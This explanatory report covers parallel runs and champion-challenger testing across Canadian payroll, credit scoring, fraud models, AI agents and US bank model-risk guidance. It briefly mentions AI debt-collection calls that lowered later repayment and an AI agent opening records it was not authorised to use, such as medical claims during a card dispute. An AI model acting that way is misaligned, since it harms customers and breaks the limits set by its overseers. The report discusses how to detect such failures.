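In *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, a page of answers to employees' questions that was current to August 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada says it is running payroll tests in Dayforce and comparing them with Phoenix, but again gives no results. It says testing with real employee data began in June 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparisons unless the department means the wider tests it had planned for that summer.

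In Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2026), the transcript of a staff briefing in March, associate deputy minister Alex Benay promises that the results of every test in the phase starting in June will be public. Two months later, his colleague Kim Steele told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that the government would run pay in both the old and new systems for all of its more than 400,000 employees. To judge such a run, outsiders would need the percentages of pay lines and of employees that matched, the largest difference still counted as a match, the number of differences from each cause, and the results of a full rerun after the corrections.

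### When the old system is wrong

A match rate measures agreement with the old system, which may be wrong. Suppose the old system pays 98.8% of employees correctly and its replacement pays everyone correctly. The two will agree on only 98.8% of payslips, so a company that requires a 99.5% match will reject the replacement even though it pays everyone correctly.

The old system gets 12 of 1,000 employees' payslips wrong. A perfect replacement would differ from it on all 12, but the 99.5% target allows only five differences. A replacement that got the other 988 right would have to repeat at least seven of the old system's errors to meet the target.

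A 98.8% match doesn't prove that the replacement is good either. The 12 differences might all be errors in the old system, and the new one might be perfect. Or the new system might repeat 12 errors that the old one makes and add 12 of its own, which would make it right only 97.6% of the time. The company can tell these cases apart only by checking payslips against the contracts. A better target would limit the number of payslips that the new system gets wrong, whether or not they match the old system's.

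The 98.8% figure is the Government of Canada's average accuracy for Phoenix in early 2026. A correctly configured Dayforce would not necessarily match Phoenix on exactly 98.8% of payslips, because the match rate depends on where Phoenix's remaining errors come from. Auditor General Karen Hogan told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that two-thirds of the pay errors her office had found in 2024–25 were data entry errors and the other third came from delays in entering data. Public Services and Procurement Canada's briefing notes, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), attribute about 70% of overpayments to late entries or late processing.

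If a manager reports a promotion three months late, both systems will calculate pay at the old salary and produce matching but incorrect payslips. With identical inputs, Dayforce could therefore match Phoenix on well over 98.8% of payslips while many employees received the wrong pay.

Canada has a large backlog of such cases. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted more than 233,000 overdue pay transactions in September 2025, affecting over 133,000 employees, and warned that existing errors could carry over into Dayforce. Clearing the backlog before a comparison gives employees the right pay and makes the old payslips a better reference. The government has started with the departments that will move first. By late March 2025, a dedicated team had cut Shared Services Canada's backlog from 12,281 cases to 1,161.

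Another safeguard is to check the new system against something other than the old one. Shared Services Canada did this in two ways during the 2023 tests. In 117 test cases, staff checked how Dayforce calculated gross pay under complicated rules for schedules and allowances, and 95% of the cases passed. For 95 Canadian Heritage accounts, the team compared net pay with the results of online calculators from the federal and Quebec tax authorities, and 87% passed. The team attributed the other 13% to recent changes in provincial tax rules that the test system didn't yet include. The samples were small, but neither check depended on Phoenix being right.

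When the payroll office finds an error in the old system, it has to correct the employee's pay as well as explain the difference. It can then add the case and the amount to a list of expected differences, so that staff don't have to investigate it again after every rerun. If the list includes a $35 overpayment by the old system and the next run shows a difference of $50 for that employee, staff still have to investigate the other $15.

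### Comparing an agent's work with an employee's

A company can compare an AI agent's work with its employees' in much the same way. It freezes the documents, matches the results case by case and field by field, and looks for the cause of each difference. Most of the causes of payroll differences have counterparts here. The agent may misread a scanned invoice, or its instructions may lack a rule. The clerk may have learned something by telephone that isn't in the file, or may have made a mistake. Two other causes are common with agents. The agent and the clerk may choose different but equally acceptable answers, and the agent may give a different answer when it handles the same case again.

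Because more than one answer can be acceptable, the company needs written rules about which answers count as equivalent. For an invoice, the rules might require the supplier, invoice number and amount to match exactly but accept either of two account codes for printer toner. For the late birthday present discussed earlier, they might accept any of the three remedies and any wording of the letter, as long as the letter gives the correct delivery date and promises nothing beyond the chosen remedy.

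The company should write these rules before anyone sees the agent's answers, because a reviewer reading a plausible answer can usually think of a reason to accept it. Two reviewers can then separately apply the rules to the same 100 pairs of answers, without knowing which answers came from the agent. If they disagree, the rule probably needs rewriting.

Even with good rules, the company has to look at the totals. Suppose a $10 voucher and a full refund of $40 are both acceptable for a late parcel. If employees always send the voucher and the agent always gives the refund, a reviewer will find nothing wrong with any single case. But over 5,000 complaints, the agent will cost the company an extra $150,000. This resembles the payroll that was 90 cents short for everyone.

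The company also needs to know how often its employees agree with each other. Suppose two experienced people separately handle the same 200 complaints and choose the same remedy in 140 of them, or 70%. Requiring the agent to choose the same remedy as an employee 90% of the time would make little sense. If the two employees' answers are equivalent under the written rules in 190 cases, that 95% rate is a more useful benchmark for the agent.

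After correcting an agent's instructions, the company should rerun every case, because the correction can affect unrelated cases. But some answers may change by chance. If 3% of answers differ between two runs of the unchanged agent, the company can't conclude much from a 2% difference after a correction.

Finally, reviewers have to check some of the cases where the agent and the employee agree. Both may have relied on the same outdated price list, or the agent may have copied a bad habit from examples of past work. Suppose both process the same 10,000 invoices and agree on 9,600. Reviewers examine all 400 differences and find that the agent was wrong in 150. They also take a random sample of 300 agreements and work out each answer from the original documents before looking at the answer the agent and the employee gave.

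If the reviewers find no errors in the sample, the other agreements could still contain some. But if 1% of agreements were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so the company can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, or fewer than 96 invoices. If the reviewers find six errors, the best estimate is that 2% of the agreements, or about 192 invoices, are wrong, although the margin of error is wide for a sample of this size. Adding the 150 known errors gives the agent an error rate of about 3.4%, compared with the 1.5% the company would have estimated by checking only the differences.

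## Giving a challenger model a share of live decisions

A bank can't find out which model assesses borrowers better by comparing their scores, so it eventually has to use the challenger for real decisions. Lenders usually do this in stages, so that the challenger affects few customers until there is some evidence in its favour.

### From old applications to new ones

The first stage is a replay. GDS Link's *How Champion-Challenger Testing Prevents Portfolio Spikes*, a page from a seller of lending software, describes running a full year of old applications through a proposed strategy to see whom it would have approved or refused. This catches gross mistakes, such as a challenger that refuses every self-employed applicant because it treats a blank employer field as unemployment. The company says a replay also shows the lender's exposure to defaults, but it can do so only for applicants who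 received a loan.

In silent scoring, the second stage, the challenger scores current applicants using the live data feeds. The bank also records each score before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can adjust the model to fit the results.

The bank then sends a small share of live applicants to the challenger, often 10%, and the rest to the champion. This shows how customers respond to the challenger's terms and how the borrowers it selects repay loans on those terms. For example, an applicant offered a loan at 19% interest may go to another lender, which a replay cannot show. FICO's *Adaptive Control* makes the same case for live testing, but acknowledges that a decision's full effect may take months or years to appear.

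If the early results are good, the bank can raise the challenger's share to 30% or 50%. A larger share makes the estimates more precise and exposes problems caused by volume. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications a month, and the challenger sends 8% of its cases to manual review while the champion sends 5%. At a 10% share, the challenger adds 30 reviews a month, which the staff may hardly notice, but at full volume it adds 300.

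The bank then replaces the champion or rejects the challenger. It can also reject a challenger at any earlier stage, and early rejection is cheaper because a challenger that fails in a replay hasn't approved any bad loans.

### Assigning applicants at random

Suppose a bank gave the challenger all the applications from its website and left the branches to the champion. Website applicants might be younger or newer to the bank, so a difference in defaults could come from the customers rather than the strategies. If the bank instead assigns applications at random, the two groups differ only by chance, even in ways the bank doesn't record. The bank can check the assignment by comparing the groups' incomes, ages and loan sizes before any outcomes are known.

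A large American car lender ran such a split after it introduced automated underwriting in 2013. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports that the lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships, half to the automated system and half to human underwriters. About 140,000 became loans. The machine-underwritten loans were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default than the human-underwritten ones, and their profitability was 2.7 percentage points higher than the latter's 26.4%. According to the paper's published version, the machine and the humans did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine did better on riskier and more complicated ones.

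These are profits per loan, but only 7% of the applications became loans. A strategy that turns 1,000 applications into 100 loans with a profit of $300 each earns $30,000, while one that makes 150 loans at $250 each earns $37,500. A lender should compare the strategies by profit per application assigned to each.

The result also depends on when it was measured. Khoei found that automated underwriting of car loans became substantially worse relative to human underwriting during the pandemic, especially for riskier borrowers.

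### Changing one thing at a time

The car lender's automated system charged about 0.44 percentage points more interest than its human underwriters did. The experiment shows that the system earned more per loan, but the higher rates make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing better borrowers rather than from charging them more.

A debt-collection trial avoided this problem. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (AEA RCT Registry) describes an experiment with 7,839 borrowers in which the same people called borrowers in both groups, and only the choice of whom to call differed. Boltz (2024) reproduces the abstract of a Dutch experiment, apparently the same one, in which an algorithm's choices brought in more repayments with fewer calls than human collection officers' choices did. Since the callers were the same, their skill on the telephone can't explain the difference.

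A bank that wants to test a new model and new prices together can use four groups, one for each combination of old and new. It can then see what each change does alone and whether the two work well together, but each group will be smaller.

### Keeping each applicant in one group

The bank should randomly assign each person to a model once, rather than assigning each application separately. Suppose the challenger decides 10% of cases and is more lenient than the champion. If the bank makes a new assignment for every application, an applicant whom the champion refuses can reapply, and has a 27% chance of reaching the challenger within three more attempts (1 − 0.9³). The challenger's group would then contain an unusually large number of persistent applicants whom the champion had already turned down.

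Earlier decisions about an existing customer also affect the results of later ones. If the challenger raises a customer's credit limit in March and the champion cuts it in June, nobody can say which strategy caused a missed payment in August.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese online lender that tests AI debt collectors against human ones. Each month, the lender takes a random 10% of the larger debts that have just become overdue. In half of these cases, AI makes the calls until the fifth day and people take over on the sixth. In the other half, people make all the calls. Borrowers who fall behind again generally stay in the same group, but the paper compares the groups only the first time borrowers go through the experiment. The type of caller might affect who falls behind again, so the borrowers who return to the two groups might no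 longer be alike.

### The applicants whom the champion refused

Suppose 10,000 people apply during silent scoring, and the two models divide them as follows.

| | Challenger would approve | Challenger would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Champion approves** | 5,500 loans, 220 defaults | 500 loans, 60 defaults |
| **Champion refuses** | 700 applicants, repayment unknown | 3,300 applicants, repayment unknown |

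The challenger looks better in the top row, where the 500 borrowers it would have refused defaulted at a rate of 12%, against 4% for the 5,500 whom both models approved. But the challenger would also have lent to 700 people whom the champion refused, and silent scoring can't show whether they would have repaid.

Which model is better depends on how many of those 700 borrowers would have defaulted. The champion approved 6,000 loans, of which 280 defaulted, a rate of 4.7%. If 4% of the 700 had defaulted, the challenger would have had 248 defaults on 6,200 loans, a lower rate of 4.0%. If 15% had defaulted, it would have had 325 defaults, a higher rate of 5.2%. The two models would have had equal default rates if about 10% of the 700 had defaulted.

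A live split produces some of the missing evidence. With a 10% share, the challenger would decide about 1,000 of these applications and approve 620, including about 70 that the champion would have refused. If the bank also records the champion's scores for the challenger's group, without acting on them, it can track how those 70 loans perform, though 70 loans are too few for a firm conclusion. The split still provides no repayment data on applicants whom both models refuse or on approved applicants who turn down the offer.

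### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders often try to fill the gap with reject inference, estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid. One common version, parcelling, groups refused applicants by score. If 20% of approved applicants with a certain score default, the lender might label 20% of the refused applicants with that score as defaulters, or 30% if it thinks they were riskier than the approved ones.

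Using the 20% figure assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded facts would have repaid equally well. That is plausible if the scorecard made every decision, but doubtful if loan officers could overrule it. An officer may approve someone below the cut-off because the officer knows the applicant is about to start a new job. Such borrowers will probably repay better than others with the same score, so using their repayment to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid makes the refused applicants look too safe. Using 30% instead allows for this, but the lender has to guess the size of the adjustment.

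To test these methods, a researcher needs to know how applicants repay when they are approved regardless of their apparent risk. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, an online lender making small loans in Spain. The data cover 39,579 approved applications and 18,047 refused ones, plus 1,967 that the lender approved at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three consecutive months. Of the loans approved in the usual way, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

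The authors built scorecards with nine methods of correcting for the missing outcomes of refused applicants and tested them all on the random sample. Only four of the nine ranked applicants better overall than a scorecard that ignored the refused ones. Among the 20% to 40% of applicants each scorecard ranked safest, the bad rate averaged 23.9% when the scorecard ignored refused applicants. The authors' own method, which adds estimated outcomes for only a selected few refused applicants, reduced the rate to 22.1%. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter raised it to 31.4%.

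A rough calculation shows why that last method did so badly. According to the paper, Monedo normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of those went bad, and the bad rate across all applicants was 66%, then about 73% to 84% of the people Monedo refused would have gone bad, and the other 16% to 27% would have repaid.

The study found that correcting the test of a scorecard helped more than correcting the scorecard itself. The corrected test gives each refused applicant a provisional outcome, drawn at random using the default probability from an existing scorecard. It then measures the new scorecard's performance on approved and refused applicants together, and averages the results over many repeated draws. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in predicting the bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

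Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that the better scorecard adds $2.97 of profit per loan, and that using the better test to choose how many applicants to approve adds $29.27. Both figures assume an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount due on each default. The $29.27 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be about $21 on a $375 loan. Even $21 is much more than the gain from the better scorecard.

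### Approving some refusals at random

Approving a random sample of applicants the bank would normally refuse gives more reliable evidence, because the bank sees whether they repay instead of guessing. The only large assumption is that next year's applicants will resemble this year's. But the FDIC manual describes lending to such people just to improve a model as "cost-prohibitive and potentially detrimental".

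Based on the Monedo study, a lender would lose about $80 on average on a $375 loan, assuming the study's average interest rate of 17.33%, a 66% bad rate and the loss of half the amount due on each default. A random sample of 1,967 such loans would cost the lender about $158,000. Many of the borrowers would also end up with a debt they couldn't repay and a damaged credit record.

A bank can run a much smaller experiment if it only needs to choose between the two models in the table. It then needs to learn about the 700 applicants on whom the models disagree, not the 3,300 whom both would refuse. It could approve a random 100 of the 700, with a low limit on each loan. If 15 default, the extra applicants the challenger would approve probably default at more than the break-even rate of 10%, although a sample of 100 is too small to be sure.

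### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Where people make the final decision, a bank may already have a natural experiment. Suppose it randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two reviewers. The strict reviewer approves 600, of whom 30 default. The lenient one approves 700, of whom 50 default. The extra 100 approvals led to 20 extra defaults, so applicants near the strict reviewer's limit default about 20% of the time.

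*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) used the nearly random assignment of loan examiners at a British high-cost lender to measure the profit from borderline applicants. By the firm's preferred measure of long-run profit, examiners were biased against immigrant and older applicants. The bias did not appear in the short-run measure the firm used to judge its examiners. A challenger model tested only on early results could have a similar bias that goes unnoticed.

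The calculation assumes that the lenient reviewer would approve everyone the strict one approves, plus 100 more. But one reviewer may worry about low income and the other about short employment, so the extra loans do not come from a single borderline group. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider this assumption particularly doubtful when the variation comes from different decision-makers. They use the differences between decision-makers to calculate a range instead of a single answer. The method also provides no information about applicants whom even the most lenient reviewer refuses.

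A bank without random assignment can still calculate a range for the default rate by assuming limits on how much refused applicants differ from approved ones. Suppose 60% of applicants with the same recorded facts were approved, and 10% of those defaulted. If the refused 40% would have defaulted at least as often but no more than twice as often, the rate for the whole group lies between 10% and 14%. If the challenger beats the champion throughout that range, the bank can choose between them without knowing the missing outcomes. If it does so in only part of the range, the bank needs a live test.

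Rambachan and colleagues applied this approach to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. A conventional analysis suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how different refused applicants would have to be for that gap to disappear, so the bank could judge whether such a difference was plausible.

### Testing a fraud model

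When a company blocks a payment, it cannot tell from the result whether the payment was fraudulent, because a thief and a genuine customer both see a refusal. Tocker (2022) explains in *Virtual Control Group*, a paper from Meta, that a company therefore cannot directly monitor how many good users it blocks. It can measure how often this happens by letting a control group of suspicious payments through, but some of those payments will be fraudulent.

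Michael Manapat, who worked on fraud models at the payments company Stripe, recommended this kind of randomness in his talk *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. Suppose a model flags 10,000 payments in a month, and the company lets a random 5% of them through. Of those 500 payments, 400 turn out to be fraudulent and 100 genuine. Each represents 20 flagged payments, so blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped about 2,000 genuine payments. If the average payment is $60, letting the 400 fraudulent ones through costs the company $24,000.

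The company can reduce the cost by letting through more of the doubtful payments and fewer of the obvious frauds. It might allow 20% of those just above the cut-off, counting each as 5 payments, and 1% of those with the highest scores, counting each as 100. Manapat describes this as concentrating a "reversal budget" where it matters most. He also warns about small samples. With these weights, a single genuine payment among the highest scores would add 100 to the estimate. But the company can use the same payments to evaluate any number of challengers without giving each one its own live split.

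Insurers face a similar choice when deciding which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. Given ten car-accident claims, the paper's method chooses one at random, with a higher chance for claims that look more suspicious. The insurer therefore sometimes investigates a claim that looked innocent, and may discover a kind of fraud the model has missed.

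Fraudsters also respond to the model, unlike most loan applicants. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), by Booking.com's fraud team, describes how fraudulent users adapt to a company's decisions. In a live split, a thief whose payment fails can try again until the more permissive model gets the case. The company should therefore assign cards, accounts or devices to a model, not individual payments. A challenger may also do well with 5% of payments because fraudsters haven't noticed it yet, then do worse once it handles every payment and fraudsters have a reason to study it.

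Disputes usually arrive weeks after the payment. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) describes the dilemma between waiting for complete results, which gives a company an outdated picture of fraud, and using recent results, which can make unreported fraud look like good performance. At a minimum, the company should compare payments of the same age. If the champion's payments are eight weeks old and the challenger's are two weeks old, the challenger will appear to have less fraud because fewer victims have checked their statements.

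*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that past checks can't guarantee the present error rate unless the company assumes some limit on how fast fraud changes. The paper's method requires the company to state this limit in advance. Suppose a company will automatically approve a group of payments only if fewer than 1% are fraudulent. Its random checks are on average four weeks old, and it assumes that the fraud rate could rise by up to 0.1 percentage points a week. The checks must then show a rate below 0.6%, because the rate could have risen by 0.4 points since.

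Deng tested the method on three public data sets with simulated checks. With no allowance for change, it approved or blocked 67% to 84% of cases automatically. People still reviewed 24% to 46% of all cases, because some checks fell on cases that would otherwise have needed no review. Too few checks delayed automation, while too many used up the staff time it was supposed to save.

### Deciding a customer's treatment by lot

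In a live split, two people with identical finances may apply on the same day and get different answers because they were randomly assigned to different models. The applicant with 206 points from the champion and 191 from the challenger would get the loan in the champion's group but not in the challenger's. A customer could reasonably object to being refused a loan for the sake of an experiment.

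American law does not forbid assigning applicants to models at random. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex and marital status, according to the FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025). Random assignment doesn't depend on any of these. But the challenger must also comply, even if it handles only 5% of applicants, so the bank has to check it for discrimination before the split begins.

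Refused applicants in the United States are also entitled to specific reasons. Telling them they were in the test group doesn't meet that requirement, and neither does giving a reason from the champion's scorecard when the challenger made the decision. The bank therefore has to record which model decided each case and make sure that the challenger can produce accurate reasons. Staff need the same record when customers call. The checklist in the FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025) covers giving people different, incomplete or misleading information about approval standards, which could easily happen if branch employees know only the champion's rules.

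The main defence of a live split is that the bank doesn't yet know which model is better. If the champion wrongly refuses good applicants, keeping everyone on it also harms people. This defence is strong when earlier stages show the two models performing about equally, and weak when the bank already expects the challenger to treat some group worse.

The bank can contain the remaining harm with exclusions and loss limits. It might exclude applicants in financial difficulty, cap each test loan at $2,000, and stop the split if the challenger's losses exceed $50,000. The Chinese lender keeps people who are late for the first time out of its AI group. But the bank learns nothing about how well the challenger works for excluded applicants. If they make up a fifth of all applicants, a successful test supports using the challenger only for the other four-fifths.

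To protect customers, a bank may have an employee reconsider every refusal by the challenger. The test then measures the challenger and the employee together. This can be a sensible permanent arrangement, but if the bank later removes the employee, it will be using a strategy it never tested.

### Which agent tasks suit a live split

For an AI agent, the most useful question is whether the company could reverse a mistake, and at what cost.

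| Task | If the agent makes a mistake | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the account for an invoice | A bookkeeper moves the entry | Live split |
| Paying a regular supplier | The company corrects the next payment | Live split with a limit on each invoice |
| Giving a refund of up to $40 | The company rarely gets the money back, but the loss is small | Live split with a limit on the total |
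| Telephoning a customer about a late payment | An employee takes over, but may not repair all the damage | Small live split with exclusions |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | The next payment may go to a thief | Agent proposes, employee decides |
| Refusing a claim for urgent medical treatment | The patient may go without treatment | Agent proposes, employee decides |

A company can reverse a mistake only if someone notices it. Suppose the agent underpays five invoices and overpays five others. The underpaid suppliers will probably complain, but the overpaid ones may keep quiet. So the company needs to check a random sample of the agent's work, even when errors are easy to correct.

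The debt-collection experiment shows that handing a case back to a person may not undo all the harm from an AI's earlier calls. By the fifth day, the lender had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount from borrowers called by AI than from those called by people. Five days after people took over, the gap was about two points, and by day 30 it was 0.8. It barely narrowed over the following 11 months, and the borrowers AI had called were one or two points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. A test that ended on day ten would have missed these lasting effects. The AI callers used prepared scripts and an obviously synthetic voice, mostly in 2021 and 2022, so the size of the effect may not apply to today's agents.

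The lender also tested upgrades to its AI by randomly assigning cases to two versions running at the same time. Choi and colleagues found that the largest improvement, in autumn 2021, raised the amount collected through day five by three percentage points. The human callers who took over on day six then collected three points less, because the better AI had already dealt with the easier borrowers, so the total was about the same. A company that splits complaints between two AI agents should also measure what happens after an employee takes over. Otherwise, it may pay for an agent that only resolves cases its staff would have easily resolved the next day.

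## Meeting banks' rules on model testing

A bank that tests a new model must also satisfy its supervisors that someone competent has checked it. The bank's rules for developing, checking, approving and monitoring the models it relies on are called model risk management. American supervisors issued guidance on these rules in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with a version that leaves out AI agents. Supervisors in Britain, Canada and Singapore define the scope of their guidance more broadly.

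### The American guidance of 2011

The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, in 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered any method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, so a credit scorecard counted as a model.

The supervisors expected banks to validate their models, which means checking that they perform as intended. Validation had three parts: reviewing whether a model's design made sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what later happened, which the supervisors called outcomes analysis.

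The guidance treated benchmarking against an alternative prediction mainly as part of monitoring. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 80 of 4,000 borrowers will default, while a credit bureau's model predicts 200. The predictions might differ because the bureau can see the borrowers' debts to other lenders. The OCC (2011), in its own copy of the guidance, also warned banks against taking too much comfort from a close match. Two models built on data from years of low unemployment may both predict too few defaults.

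The guidance also recommended "parallel outcomes analysis" when a bank adjusts a model it already uses. Staff test the forecasts of the original and adjusted models against the same outcomes. Say the original model predicts 300 defaults among 10,000 cardholders and the adjusted one predicts 380. If 400 have defaulted a year later, the adjusted model was more accurate. If it had done no better than the original, the bank would probably have needed to change it further, or redesign it, before switching to it.

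A correct total isn't enough, though. A model that gave every cardholder a 4% chance of default would predict exactly 400 defaults and be useless for deciding who should get a card. The guidance therefore recommended a range of tests, some to measure forecast accuracy and others to measure how well a model ranks customers by risk.

Parallel outcomes analysis is similar to silent scoring, and a bank can also do it as a replay. It therefore leaves the same gap in the evidence about applicants the original model refused.

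### Independent challenge

The supervisors also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by people who understand it, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed. The term does not refer to challenger models. Under the 2011 guidance, people who had built a model or would use it were generally not supposed to validate it. They could do some of the validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically.

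People who use a model every day are poor substitutes for an independent reviewer, because they are less likely to question results that benefit them. A sales team that earns a bonus on each loan will soon complain if a model rejects good applicants, but may never mention that it approves bad ones.

A champion-challenger test needs the same independent review. If the challenger's developers choose the end date after seeing the results, they can stop the test in the month when their model looks best. A reviewer from outside the team can check that the bank fixed the end date beforehand, assigned applicants at random and counted every default.

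The OCC also expected banks to study overrides, the cases in which employees ignore or reverse a model's output. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, often mean the model needs revision. A company whose employees approve an AI agent's actions one by one can use the same evidence. If they rewrite 30 of every 100 emails the agent drafts, and the rewritten ones bring fewer complaints, the agent isn't ready to write to customers unsupervised, even if the other 70 are good.

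### The replacement of April 2026

The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, many people had considered the old version too prescriptive but unclear in important places. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is shorter and leaves more to each bank's judgment.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
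|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic is out, and so is rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| First use | Checks in proportion to the risk, with other controls where checks weren't feasible | Validation generally comes first; if it can't, the bank considers limits on use or closer monitoring |
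| Adjusted models | Test the original and adjusted models against the same outcomes | No mention of this comparison |
| Banks concerned | All those under the agencies' supervision, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

Under the new definition, a rule that blocks a card after three wrong PINs is not a model. A scorecard is still a model because its builders used statistics to choose the points, even though applying it only takes addition.

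The effort a bank puts into a model should depend on how much the model matters, which the agencies call materiality. Materiality depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. A model used to decide $3 billion of car loans needs rigorous checks. If a model estimates how many leaflets a branch will hand out, the bank may only have to keep it on a list and notice if someone starts using it for something important. A model that affects little business can still be material if the bank needs it to meet a regulatory requirement.

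A challenger that decides 5% of real applications is already in use, even if the bank calls it a test, so under the rule about first use, validation should generally come before the live split. The reviewer therefore has to rely on the replay, the silent scores and the design of the model. The agencies allow for urgent needs. If a new kind of card fraud appears on Monday, a bank might start using an unvalidated fraud model on Wednesday, but only for online payments above $500, and have staff check a sample of its refusals every day.

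The guidance is not enforceable in itself. The agencies state that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", and the FDIC (2026) repeated this in its announcement. In a footnote, the agencies add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner shouldn't criticise a bank merely because it has no benchmark for its mortgage model, but can object to the bank's lending practice if it has lent heavily on the strength of a model that nobody checked.

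Banks are unlikely to abandon their old procedures. Orrick, another law firm, notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the earlier guidance. The agencies also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 text on examining credit scoring models, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change.

### Champion-challenger testing as one way to comply

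SR 26-2 doesn't mention champion-challenger testing or parallel runs. The agencies describe the evidence that good practice produces, and each bank chooses how to obtain it. A bank could test a new mortgage model without any challenger by using it to predict defaults on loans from a past period that the developers hadn't used, and then comparing the predictions with what happened. (The international Basel rules on bank capital did give rise to a compulsory parallel run, but for calculating capital, not for choosing a model.)

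Champion-challenger testing is still a good source of the evidence the agencies describe. Silent scoring and a live split both supply results for the outcomes analysis. If the bank keeps a small split running after the switch, with the old champion deciding 5% of cases, it can also keep comparing the two models as part of its monitoring.

But a challenger can win a fair test and still be unsuitable. Suppose it relies heavily on how long applicants have had their current mobile number. It might predict well this year, then fail when a telephone company reissues numbers to a million customers. A reviewer who examines the design can see this weakness in advance, whereas a comparison of default rates will show it only after the model has failed.

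### Why the guidance leaves out AI agents

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI from the guidance on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank still determines suitable controls for any tool outside the guidance through its existing risk management and governance. The guidance does cover other kinds of AI, such as conventional machine-learning models that score payments for fraud.

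The guidance can apply to only part of a decision. Suppose a customer disputes a $90 card payment. A conventional model estimates a 35% chance of fraud. An AI agent then reads that estimate, checks the merchant's records and decides whether to refund the money. The guidance covers the model but not the agent.

The exclusion can be seen as a relief. The 2011 guidance called for validation of every material change to a model. If a supplier replaces an agent's underlying model every two months and a full validation takes three, the bank would always be validating a version it no longer used. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators consider the technology too fast-moving for definitive guidance, but argues that banks still have to face its risks.

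American Banker, a trade newspaper, concluded that the federal agencies had left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves, especially concerns about agents. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the agencies.

The size of the gap depends on which other rules apply. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have usable tools. Quartz (2026) reported in June that examiners were extending their existing tools for models, outside suppliers and consumer protection to cover AI. They were paying particular attention to whether AI tools used information without authorization. A withheld run can produce evidence on this if the bank logs every record the agent opens as well as its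 answer. The log would show, for example, if an agent read a customer's medical insurance claims while handling a card dispute, which is a failure even if the agent settled the dispute correctly.

State regulators have been more forthcoming. Their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, though many are small.

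These tools let an examiner ask sensible questions about an agent, but regulators still haven't told banks how much testing is enough. In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request asks the public for evidence and opinions, usually as a step towards new guidance. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it.

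### The OCC's questions for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess "super intelligence". Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses this term for everything it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance leaves out.

The OCC's framework for examiners creates no new duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Even so, a bank that knows what an examiner may ask would be wise to prepare an answer.

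The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase, with less weight given to how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The April definition of a model, by contrast, excludes software based on how it works, regardless of the damage it could do.

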